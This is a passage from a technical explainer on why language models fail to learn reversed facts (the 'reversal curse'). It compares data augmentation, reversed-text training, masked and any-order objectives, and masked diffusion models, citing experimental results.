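Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. The model answered almost none of the reverse questions correctly when trained on forward facts alone, but about 50% when the training data included the added sentences. The result was similar for parents and children.

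The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not produce this improvement. With sentences of that form, the language model never learned the reverse. The successful version used three kinds of question and answer, and repeated the first kind six times:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

This wording turns the task into a different kind of inference. If a model learns that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan, it may infer that Mike speaks Japanese too. Here, "Alice's husband" has the name Bob and the wife Alice. Bob shares that name, so the model can infer that his wife is also Alice. The two wordings are mathematically equivalent in the one-layer model, but only this one worked in the language model.

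Unlike the simpler sentence, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains the model to answer a question about a wife with the right name, even though it still doesn't identify the husband. The experiment shows that a model can learn a reverse fact without seeing the two names in that order, if someone writes suitable sentences for the relation.

The same sentence also teaches the model a shortcut, which is to copy the name that follows "wife of". Early in training, it almost always gave Bob as the wife of Bob. This error became much rarer, then slowly increased again. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was close to 100% when each name was a one-token number, about 50% for ordinary two-token names, and 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The failure can therefore be avoided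 in some cases, but this method is far from a general remedy.

### Reversing text while keeping names intact

A more direct solution is to give the model the missing order. Golovneva and colleagues train on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse. The reversed text works like a second language, and they hope facts learned in it carry over to ordinary text.

How they reverse the text matters a lot. Reversing every word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model learns to produce the name backwards. They therefore tried two other methods. One reverses the text but keeps names intact. The other cuts the text into random segments of up to k tokens and reverses only the order of the segments. They compared the methods on artificial facts with names of different lengths. All the facts appeared forwards and half also appeared in reverse, and they tested the other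 half in reverse.

| Training method | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every word reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments, up to 2 tokens | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random segments, up to 5 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The segments have to be long enough to contain the whole answer. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text about invented people that gave the name first, its accuracy at finding the name from the description rose from 0% to 89.7% with names kept intact, and to 99.0% with random segments of up to 25 tokens. When the description came first in the text, the model had to produce a full description from a name. Keeping only names intact barely helped, with accuracy at 6.0%, because the words of the description were still backwards. Random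 segments raised accuracy to 70.0%.

What the model learns also depends on how much text comes before the name. Golovneva and colleagues used artificial biographies that always begin with the person's name, so the name comes last in the reversed versions. A model trained with names intact produced the right name 99.0% of the time when given all six details, but almost never when given only the date of birth. They think the model had linked the name to all the details together rather than to each one separately.

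Gains were smaller for real facts. Pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters had to name the celebrity child of a given parent. With ten tries per question, a model trained only on ordinary text found 3.9% of the answers, and a model trained partly on reversed text found 10.4%. The second model used the same amount of computation but half as much original text. In 95% of its reversed text, the word order was reversed even within names, because finding the names took a lot of computation.

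Reversal had little effect on other abilities. Across nine standard benchmarks, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens in both directions with random segments averaged 48.8. A model trained on the same text only forwards averaged 47.5, and one trained on 2 trillion tokens forwards averaged 49.4. Reversed text is therefore useful when new text is scarce, but new text is slightly better for general ability.

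### Arbitrary pairs and functions with a rule

No rule connects the name Daphne Barrington with a particular film. A model that has learned which film each director directed can find a film's director only by storing the reverse link or by searching through the directors. Seeing other pairs in both directions does not teach the model the reverse link for a pair it has seen in only one direction.

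Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that showing a model most facts in both directions does little to help it reverse the rest. They used 20,000 artificial facts, all but 200 of which appeared in both directions. After ordinary next-token training, the model gave almost no correct answers when asked for the 200 in reverse.

Other training objectives, such as masking, can teach the reverse. Masking makes the model predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, had already raised reverse accuracy from zero to at least 74% by changing only the objective. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that masking works only if the model sometimes has to predict the first entity, A. When they never hid A, reverse accuracy fell to zero.

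Even when masking worked, it seemed to make the model store each direction separately instead of teaching it to reverse a fact. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple linear classifier could not reliably distinguish such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The two representations could still be connected in a more complicated way.

A function such as adding 14 is different because its inverse follows from the rule. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of 19 simple functions. Each example gave a function's meaningless six-letter name and an input, followed by the output. No example stated the rule. The researchers then asked the model for an input that would produce a given output, without letting it write out any reasoning.

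The models could often do this, although they had only seen inputs before outputs. Accuracy varied between functions, and the paper reports it only in charts. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse did not apply because the functions were simple rules rather than arbitrary links between new names, and because the model had already learned to invert such functions in pretraining.

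A further experiment makes it unlikely that the models were looking up stored pairs. It used functions such as adding 883, each with nearly 4,000 possible inputs. The amount of training data was the same, so more than half of the possible pairs probably never appeared in training in either order. The models could still invert the functions, so they had probably learned the rule and worked backwards from it.

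They also did well when given a rule, such as adding 5, and asked which of five function names it belonged to. The five names were in the prompt, so the model could check each one in the direction it had learned, as in the recognition tests on real facts. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the model reversed an arbitrary pair, even though the names were random.

A model may be unable to compute the inverse of an operation even when the operation follows a simple rule. Multiplication has a simple rule, yet the model trained on products before their primes learned almost nothing about factoring. GPT-3.5 also did not learn every rule in a form it could state. It described subtracting 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to describe adding 5.

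### Relations that should not be reversed

"Alice likes Bob" states the same fact as "Bob is liked by Alice", but it does not imply that Bob likes Alice. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes a fact as A R B and its valid reverse as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation R. Swapping the two names and keeping the same relation is correct only for symmetric relations such as "is married to", so a model that makes the swap for other relations has learned something false.

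The usual summary of the curse, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", leaves out that only some such statements can be reversed. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can be reversed because the description fits exactly one person, but "John is tall" cannot. Zhu and colleagues use the second example to explain why developers should not simply change the loss to strengthen both directions equally, since a model trained that way might learn to write "tall is John".

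Even a valid reverse question may have many answers. John is only one of a very large number of correct answers to "Who is tall?" A good predictor should spread its probability over all of them, so a low probability for John after "tall" would not be a sign of the reversal curse.

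## Training a model to predict in any order

A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" learns to predict the film from the name. Reversed copies of the text can teach the opposite prediction, but the developer has to decide which parts to reverse and which to keep intact. Any-order training leaves the text unchanged and trains the model to predict tokens from many subsets of the other tokens, so the model sometimes has to predict the name from the film.

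### Random orders

In permutation training, the training program draws a random order for each text, and the model predicts the tokens in that order. Each token keeps a label giving its original position, and the model also receives the position it must predict next. "The cat sat" therefore remains the same sentence even if the model predicts "sat" first.

For a text of two tokens, the average loss over both orders is:

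½ [−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁)] + ½ [−log p(x₂) − log p(x₁ | x₂)]

The first bracket is the ordinary left-to-right loss. The second contains p(x₁ | x₂), the reverse conditional that ordinary training leaves out. For a perfect predictor, both brackets have the same expected value by the chain rule, so averaging over orders does not raise the loss.

A real network has much more to learn from any-order training, though. On a text of four tokens, a left-to-right model learns four conditionals. In any-order training, any of the four tokens can be the target, and each of the other three can be visible or hidden, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 conditionals. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula as n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n tokens, which comes to 5,120 for ten tokens.

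XLNet, an early language model trained on random orders, avoided some of this work by predicting only about the last sixth of the tokens in each order. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues argue in *The Factorization Curse* (2024) that this limits how well such a model can store facts, because nobody knows in advance which tokens make up a name.

### Masking at one rate and at every rate

Masking can train the same conditionals without an explicit order. The training program hides some tokens at random, and the network predicts each one from the visible tokens on both sides. BERT, a language model from 2018, trained with a fixed masking rate of 15%.

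Kitouni and colleagues describe two problems with hiding tokens at a fixed rate. First, long names are rarely hidden completely. If each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, a five-token name is fully hidden about once in 13,000 times, and otherwise the visible tokens make any hidden ones easier to predict. Second, a network trained on texts that are about 85% visible is badly prepared to write one from nothing.

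Uniform-rate masking draws a new rate t between 0 and 1 for each text and hides each token with probability t. The five-token name then vanishes one time in six. The loss is:

loss = E[ (1/t) × Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens) ], summed over the hidden tokens xᵢ

The factor 1/t keeps the high rates from dominating. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about ten tokens and each counts ten times, while a rate of 0.5 hides about fifty and each counts twice.

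This loss equals the average loss over random orders. With two tokens, the program hides both with probability t² and only the first with probability t(1 − t). Dividing by t and averaging over all rates gives each case a weight of one half, the same as every term in the permutation formula. For the letters "qu", a perfect predictor's loss is half of 6.91 + 3.58 + 3.33 + 0, or 6.91 nats, the same as in either fixed order.

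The argument for longer texts is similar. If a random order stops at a random point, the tokens predicted so far form a random subset, and each remaining token is equally likely to be next in the order. A network can therefore predict all the remaining tokens at once and average the results.

A masked diffusion model is a network trained with this loss and used to generate text. It starts with every token hidden, predicts them all, keeps some of the predictions and repeats the process for the rest. It can keep the most confident predictions, wherever they are, or always keep the leftmost one, which produces text in the usual order. Keeping several tokens per step is faster, but they may not fit together because the network chooses each one independently. If "Tom Cruise" and "Brad Pitt" are equally good answers, it may write "Tom Pitt".

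Autoregressive models often get a limited form of this training, called fill-in-the-middle. A developer cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, with markers to show where each part belongs. The model still predicts from left to right, but when it reaches the middle part it has already processed the text on both sides. This is useful for filling gaps in a computer program.

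Fill-in-the-middle rearranges only three large blocks of text and keeps the normal order inside each one. In principle it can teach a reverse fact, if the cuts put the director's name in the middle block and the film in the block that originally followed it, but a random cut rarely falls exactly in front of a name.

### The factorization curse

Kitouni and colleagues see the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure, which they call the factorization curse. A model has this failure if the probability it gives a text depends on the order in which it predicts the tokens. On this view, the problem is that training covered only some of the conditional probabilities, not that the model fails to understand that one relation is the inverse of another.

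The first test measured recall of arbitrary pairs, each with a key and a value of several tokens. The models trained on all the pairs and some of the questions, then answered questions they had not seen. A forward question gives the key and asks for the value, and a backward question gives the value and asks for the key. The second test used biographies of 10,000 fictional people. Its forward questions asked for the birth date, and its backward questions asked for the name. The last test used passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly correct.

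| Training | Pairs, forward | Pairs, backward | Biographies, forward | Biographies, backward | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Left to right, plus token-reversed text | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21 | 22 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Masking at every rate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 11 | 7.9 |

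Token-reversed text fails because it teaches names backwards, as Golovneva and colleagues also found. The model learns the probability of "Barrington" given the film, and of "Daphne" given the film and "Barrington". To answer a normal question, it needs the probability of "Daphne" given only the film, which neither the original nor the reversed text trains. Uniform-rate masking trains this probability whenever it hides the whole name and leaves the film visible. Names of one token don't have this problem.

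Reversing the text while keeping names intact also solved the task with pairs, but it caused errors when the relation was not symmetric. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. A model trained on reversed chains confused A with C in 44% of its answers. Putting a marker around the reversed text removed these errors. The model trained with uniform-rate masking made no such errors, so it had not simply learned to swap names.

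The backward score of 68% on biographies comes from questions that give only the birth date. When Golovneva and colleagues trained a model on reversed biographies, it could name the person from all six details but almost never from the date alone. Masking at random rates hides different combinations of details, so the model sometimes has to predict the name from very few details. That may explain the difference, although the two experiments used different training setups.

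The Wikipedia results are much weaker. Even Mistral, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, answered only 21% of forward and 5.2% of backward questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passages. The other models had about 100 million parameters and started from random weights. In a second version of the test, a model could have seen the opposite question about the same fact during training. Uniform-rate masking then scored 66% forwards and 46% backwards, against 28% and 6.2% for left-to-right training. The masked model could often reverse a fact it had seen in a short question, so much of the difficulty seems to be in learning a fact from a long passage.

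On the star graph, where a model must find the arm that leads to a given goal, a model trained with uniform-rate masking found every path. Left-to-right training scored 50%, no better than choosing between the two arms at random, and 49% with reversed text added. When most of the path is hidden, the model cannot rely on copying the next connection from the step before.

The objectives ran on different architectures, which could have affected the comparison, but the researchers report consistent results when they used one architecture for every objective.

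### One stored link, used from both sides

Masking does not fully explain why the model can answer the reverse question. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to solve "? is B", where "?" is the hidden word, but the reverse question is "B is ?", with the hidden word on the other side. Jeon, Shin and colleagues, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, propose that both cases use the same stored link.

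Their theory covers a masked model with one layer. It uses the same kind of weight table, Y, as the one-layer proof by Zhu and colleagues. Each visible token x adds α × Y[x, A] to the score for A, where α is the share of attention that the hidden position gives to x. The argument has three steps:

1. **Training.** When A is hidden and B is visible, training raises Y[B, A] and lowers the other weights in row B. An autoregressive model trained on the same sentence changes row A instead.
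2. **Storage.** The weight Y[B, A] is the same wherever B stands in the sentence, because position affects only the attention α.
3. **Retrieval.** The question "B is ?" uses the same weight, so A gets a higher score if the hidden position pays enough attention to B.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens, all weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1 and half the attention is on B. One training step raises Y[B, A] to 0.495 and lowers the other weights in row B to −0.005. If the reverse question also puts half its attention on B, the probability of A rises from 1% to about 1.3%, counting only B's contribution. In the autoregressive model of Zhu and colleagues, that probability stays at exactly 1%.

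The second and third steps depend on how the network represents position. Older models add a position vector to each token, so what they store about B can vary with its position. RoPE, which most current language models use, instead rotates the vectors that determine attention. Jeon and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions about those vectors, that with RoPE the attention scores for B on the left and on the right are positively correlated on average. ALiBi, another method, only adds a distance-dependent number to each attention score, so the correlation is perfect.

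They tested this on strings of ten characters, each with a lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and eight zeros. The lowercase letter always came first in training. The models then had to supply the lowercase letter in either order:

| Position encoding of the masked model | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (learned) | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

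A one-layer autoregressive model got 99.8% right in the trained order and 0% in reverse. The 0% score is partly due to the training text, in which only zeros ever follow an uppercase letter, so a left-to-right model learns to predict a zero there. On longer strings of up to 40 characters, the masked model with RoPE still got between 34% and 56% right in reverse.

The pattern also appeared in large models. The researchers fine-tuned autoregressive models and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), on facts in one direction only. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy in the trained direction, then in reverse.

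| Training facts | LLaDA | Dream | Qwen-2.5 7B | Qwen-3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7 / 48.3 | 62.0 / 50.0 | 89.9 / 0.5 | 99.0 / 3.0 |
| Child to parent | 87.7 / 43.7 | 83.0 / 54.0 | 89.0 / 1.4 | 100 / 1.0 |
| T-REx, a collection of general facts | 92.3 / 81.5 | 83.0 / 35.0 | 89.8 / 2.3 | 100 / 0 |

The parents and children are real people, so the models may have learned some of the answers before the one-way training. But the probability of the correct reverse answer rose during that training in both masked models, which earlier learning would not explain.

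### Separate entries for the two directions

The finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that masking seems to make a model store each direction separately appears to contradict this. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Jeon and colleagues | Coda-Forno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One-layer networks, LLaDA and Dream | A small transformer, BERT-Large and Gemma-3 4B |
| What they compared | Attention scores and the effects of training on the weights | Activations while the model answers |
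| Reversed examples of other facts in training | None | Yes, for 40% to 99% of the facts |

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained BERT-Large by masking. They trained Gemma, an autoregressive model, to predict each complete text after a masked copy of it, as in "? > B" followed by "A > B". BERT reversed 60.2% of facts about invented creatures and 86.4% of facts about fictional celebrities. Gemma reversed 16.7% and 45.0%.

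The drop to 0% when training never hid A also fits the shared-storage account. In the one-layer theory, the weight from B to A grows only when A is the target. Similarly, in the forward direction, a masked model could not complete "A > ?" when training never hid B, although it had seen "A > B" in training.

The distance Coda-Forno and colleagues found between the representations of a fact and its reverse may not be a conflict either. They compared the activations for "A > ?" with those for "B < ?", where < is the inverse of >. These questions have different answers, B and A, and use different weights even in the one-layer theory, Y[A, B] and Y[B, A]. In that theory, "? > B" and "B < ?" share a weight because both require predicting A from B. So both findings could be correct if a masked model stores two links for each fact and can use each from either side of the sentence.

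Position encoding could also matter. BERT uses learned absolute positions, which gave the weakest transfer in the experiment with letters. BERT could still do well on reverse questions because its training data included many other facts in both directions.

The reversed examples also taught the models when a reversal is valid. Given "B > ?", which would be false if completed with A, they never answered A. The strings of letters, by contrast, contain no relation, so a model that ignored order completely would get every answer right. This could explain the near-perfect result with ALiBi. Jeon and colleagues say their theory does not cover how a model learns the meaning of an inverse relation, or when it might reverse facts that it should not.

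According to the one-layer theory, hiding only A should strengthen the link needed to answer the reverse question. But when Coda-Forno and colleagues varied which parts of each fact they hid, the small transformer trained by ordinary masking did not reliably reverse facts unless they hid B as well. Deeper networks may need something more than the shared weight, or the small transformer's position encoding may have prevented it from sharing the weight.

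Neither study ran a direct test, which would involve training a deep network on facts in only one direction, with a clearly marked inverse relation, and comparing its activations for "? > B" and "B < ?".

### What any-order training costs

Xue and colleagues measured how prediction order affects learning speed by training networks with the same architecture on the same web text, changing only the order. The loss fell much more slowly at first with random orders than from left to right. Learning was also much slower with a single random order used throughout, so having many orders to learn is only part of the problem. Shuffling tokens only within small blocks gave a speed in between.

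When 10% of the training examples went from left to right, the any-order model became much better at left-to-right prediction, and its loss on random orders also fell. The model apparently learned patterns from the left-to-right examples that are useful in other orders. The models tested had at most 350 million parameters, and the researchers measured loss and generation speed but not performance on practical tasks.

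Most masked diffusion models let every position attend to every other, so they must reprocess the whole text at each step. The network of Xue and colleagues attends only to tokens it has already received, so it can reuse earlier computation. It generated text 25 times as fast as SEDD, a comparable diffusion model. But its predictions depend on the order in which it received the visible tokens, which gives it even more to learn. For four tokens, there are 64 cases instead of 32. Its text was also less fluent than SEDD's, with a perplexity of 136 against 82 as measured by GPT-2, unless the researchers restricted it to likelier words.

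In experiments by Kitouni and colleagues, models learned to answer backward questions late in training. On the biographies, the backward score was still improving after 20,000 training steps, long after the forward score had reached 100%. On Wikipedia facts, both scores were still improving after 300,000 steps. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since predicting the last word of a novel from a few scattered words is much harder than predicting the next word. They suggest starting with easy predictions and gradually adding harder ones.

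Masked models were often worse in the forward direction too. Uniform-rate masking answered 11% of the forward Wikipedia questions, compared with 14% for left-to-right training. LLaDA and Dream mostly learned the one-way facts less completely than the Qwen models. Dream reached only 62%, compared with 99% for Qwen-3.5. These models differ in more than their training objective, so the size of that gap is weak evidence of masking's effect.

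### Whether a free order helps reasoning

A model that can fill in tokens in any order still has to choose an order. Kim and colleagues trained a masked model that did well on Sudoku by filling in the clearest cells first. Each correct digit makes the remaining cells easier, and the puzzle has only one solution, so the model loses nothing by leaving the hard cells for later.

Results differ for mathematics and code. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders for generating text with the same masked diffusion models. The first order went through the text in blocks of 32 tokens, filling in the tokens the model was most confident about first within each block, while the second always filled in the leftmost missing token. With one attempt per problem, the confidence-based order did about as well as the left-to-right order, and in many cases better. With many attempts,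 the left-to-right order solved more problems.

The difference was large on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. After 1,024 attempts at each problem, LLaDA had solved 35 (21.3%) only when generating from left to right and one (0.6%) only when generating in the free order. With repeated attempts, the model solved fewer problems as the researchers enlarged the blocks, which gave it more freedom over the order.

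Their explanation concerns words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since", which are hard to predict because the argument could go in several directions at that point. A left-to-right model has to pick one, and different attempts explore different directions. The free-order model tends to skip such a word and fill in easier text after it. By the time it returns, the later text mostly determines the word. The model is then like a writer who already has the conclusion and needs a sentence that leads to it. The measured uncertainty at these words was much lower in the free order, although the average over all words was about the same.

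This matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward correct solutions that the model produces. Ni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train LLaDA with only left-to-right generation, then tested it with its usual free order. It solved 89.1% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 45.1% of the competition problems in MATH-500. The best of the free-order training methods they reproduced under the same conditions scored 86.9% and 41.8%. The trained model could still fill in several tokens at once. On a programming test, its lead over the original LLaDA grew from 10.6 points with one token per step to 25.5 points with about five.

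Predicting in any order does help when the required format puts the answer before the working, as it did for LLaDA. Yu and colleagues also tested Dream. Its gap between the two formats on GSM8K was 46%, compared with 2% for LLaDA and 67% for Qwen. Dream's developers built it from an autoregressive model, and it may have kept some of that model's dependence on order. The advantage of predicting in any order also shrank on long outputs, and on problems where the answer was about as easy to predict as the steps leading to it.

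Confidence is only one way to choose the next token, so these results do not show that every free order harms reasoning. *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) used the correct solutions to work out a good order, then trained a separate planner to imitate it. The planner improved accuracy on logical reasoning without changing the model that predicts the tokens. In *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, Hong, Lee and Ye (2026) trained a model to learn the order and the predictions together. It did better than other discrete diffusion models on several language modeling benchmarks. The usual rule of predicting the easiest token first may be a larger problem than the freedom to predict in any order.

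### Masked diffusion models in 2026

Most language models are still autoregressive, as Dieleman notes in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026). Among diffusion models for text, methods that work directly on tokens, including masking, have dominated for several years. Dieleman sees a revival of continuous methods, which instead add noise to numerical representations of the text.

Simple masking remains the usual starting point for open diffusion models. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) begins with it, then adds techniques that address its weaknesses, such as generating text in blocks so the length can vary and letting the model correct tokens it has already written.

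Developers now promote diffusion mainly for its speed. In June 2026, Google introduced DiffusionGemma, an open model that uses discrete diffusion, the broader family to which masked diffusion belongs. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) advertises text generation up to four times as fast. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026), the model refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces about 1,500 tokens per second on one high-end chip.

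Google made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, on less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4 was trained on. DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right with only a small loss of quality. Converting a model this way takes much less compute than training a diffusion model from scratch, but most of what the model has learned comes from left-to-right training. Judging by Dream, a converted model may keep some of its dependence on left-to-right order.
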